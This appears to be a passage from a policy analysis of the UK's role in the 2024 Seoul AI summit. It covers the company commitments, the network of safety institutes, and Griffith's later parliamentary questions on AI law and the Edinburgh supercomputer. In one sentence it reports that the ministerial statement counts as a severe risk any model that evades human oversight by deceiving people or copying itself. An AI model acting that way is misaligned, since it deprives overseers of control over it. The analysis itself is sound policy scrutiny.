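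A similar objection applies to the tests. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quotes a critique, based partly on conversations with evaluators, which found that current evaluation practices served companies better than regulators or the public. Commercial incentives lead large firms to check for failures that would embarrass them, which may not be the ones that would most harm society. A company could then keep every promise it made in Seoul and still miss a serious danger for which it had never set a threshold.

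Governments made two agreements of their own. In one, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents in which AI caused harm, and try to make their technical work compatible. The network extended the approach of the US agreement to a larger group. Bhatti told MPs that the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had "all established" such bodies since Bletchley. This was an exaggeration. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, South Korea and Canada were among the countries that had so far only announced that they would set one up, and the EU planned to use an office it had created under its AI Act.

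The other agreement was the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed on 22 May. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the signatories recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without help. They agreed to work on proposals for risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to discuss them before the summit in France. Bhatti said, less precisely, that countries had agreed to set the thresholds.

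Bryant also asked whether China had signed. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and its representatives took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but it is not on the list of signatories. A threshold for dangerous models is less useful if a country with several leading developers has not accepted it, although Zhipu's signature on the company commitments partly made up for this.

Griffith was therefore right that Seoul built on Bletchley. It is more doubtful that the summit did much to "tackle" the risks, since governments mostly agreed to keep measuring and discussing them. The companies' promise to hold back a dangerous model was the only result that could have prevented harm directly, and it depended on the companies' own judgement.

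On 23 May, Bhatti said that the Institute had carried out its "first pre-deployment testing" of advanced systems for harmful capabilities, a claim that would have helped him against Rodda the day before. He did not name the models or their developers. The Institute had just published results from other tests, on models that the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes as publicly available. Bryant asked directly whether the companies at Bletchley had shared their models before releasing them, and Bhatti did not answer the question.

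### Was the agenda too broad?

A common criticism of the Seoul summit was that innovation and inclusivity took attention away from safety. Many international bodies already discussed how to spread the benefits of AI, while Bletchley had been unusual in concentrating on the dangers of the most advanced models. CSIS thought the criticism had "some merit", and noted that attendance and press coverage were down. But it replied that organisers had billed Seoul as a "mini summit", and that the network of institutes was a substantial result. Seoul turned the idea of a safety institute, established at Bletchley, into a cooperative effort among many governments.

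This is a good answer to anyone who thought the summit was a waste of time. It is less convincing as a defence of the agenda, because the network came out of the safety discussions and would have been just as possible without the other two subjects. The French summit also partly supported the critics. CSIS reported that safety would be only one of its five topics, and the hosts called it the AI Action Summit. The UK declined to sign the summit's final declaration in February 2025, partly because ministers thought the declaration did not address national security enough.

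The government has been gentle in holding companies to what they signed. In July 2025 an MP asked how ministers would ensure that signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. In another question, the MP asked for the government's assessment of whether Google had complied, as it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without at first publishing a report on its safety tests. Clark's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), repeated this expectation and mentioned discussions with Google DeepMind.

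### Griffith on AI after the election was called

Sunak called a general election on the afternoon of 22 May, a few hours after Griffith's remarks about Seoul. In June Griffith opened the annual conference of the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge University body that connects researchers with officials. Bradbury (2024), in *CSaP Annual Conference*, reports that he called for scientific evidence at the heart of government, more risk-taking in the public sector and thoughtful use of data when social media was speeding up decisions. The report includes no remark by him about AI. An audience member later asked a panel that did not include Griffith whether Britain could act as a regulator or international broker for AI, and Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, gave Bletchley as a good example of Britain acting as a broker.

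In opposition he became shadow science secretary and began questioning Labour about AI law. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Griffith* lists three relevant questions dated 22 July 2024. He asked whether Kyle had talked to Cabinet colleagues about the "potential merits" of AI legislation, whether Kyle had discussed the EU's AI Act with European counterparts, and what Kyle had said to his American counterpart about expanding AI regulation. Three days later Griffith asked whether the government would publish an AI strategy. In its replies, the department restated Labour's plan for binding rules and said it would talk to the EU, the United States and others while developing them.

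These questions do not show that Griffith wanted a new law. MPs routinely ask about the "potential merits" of policies they oppose, because the phrase lets them raise a subject without taking a position. Griffith's interest in what Brussels and Washington were doing fits his earlier view that Britain could compete through more agile regulation. He did not mention the Institute or model testing in any of the four questions.

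His longest remarks on the subject in this period were about computing power. When Labour shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer in August, Griffith called it "a terrible blow to the UK tech sector", according to Holyrood. He also wrote on X that AI and the supercomputer had both benefited from Conservative increases in research spending, The Herald reported. Arguing with Kyle in the Commons on 2 September, he said the University of Edinburgh had already invested £30 million in the machine and urged Kyle to "lock horns with the Treasury" and save the project.

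Griffith gave the supercomputer's cost as £1.3 billion, but Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) puts it at £800 million. The £1.3 billion was the total that Labour had withdrawn, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, to which the Institute had priority access. The cut to the Research Resource was more closely connected to AI safety, but Griffith did not raise it in the debate. Kyle repeated his objection about funding to a parliamentary committee in November, saying the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place". Labour revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

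In the same September speech, Griffith praised the use of AI in the health service and told Kyle to "filter out naysayers", including trade unions worried about jobs. He described disruptive technology as good for the public and vital to growth, and did not mention the risks of advanced models. He became shadow business secretary that November and has made no known statement on AI safety since.
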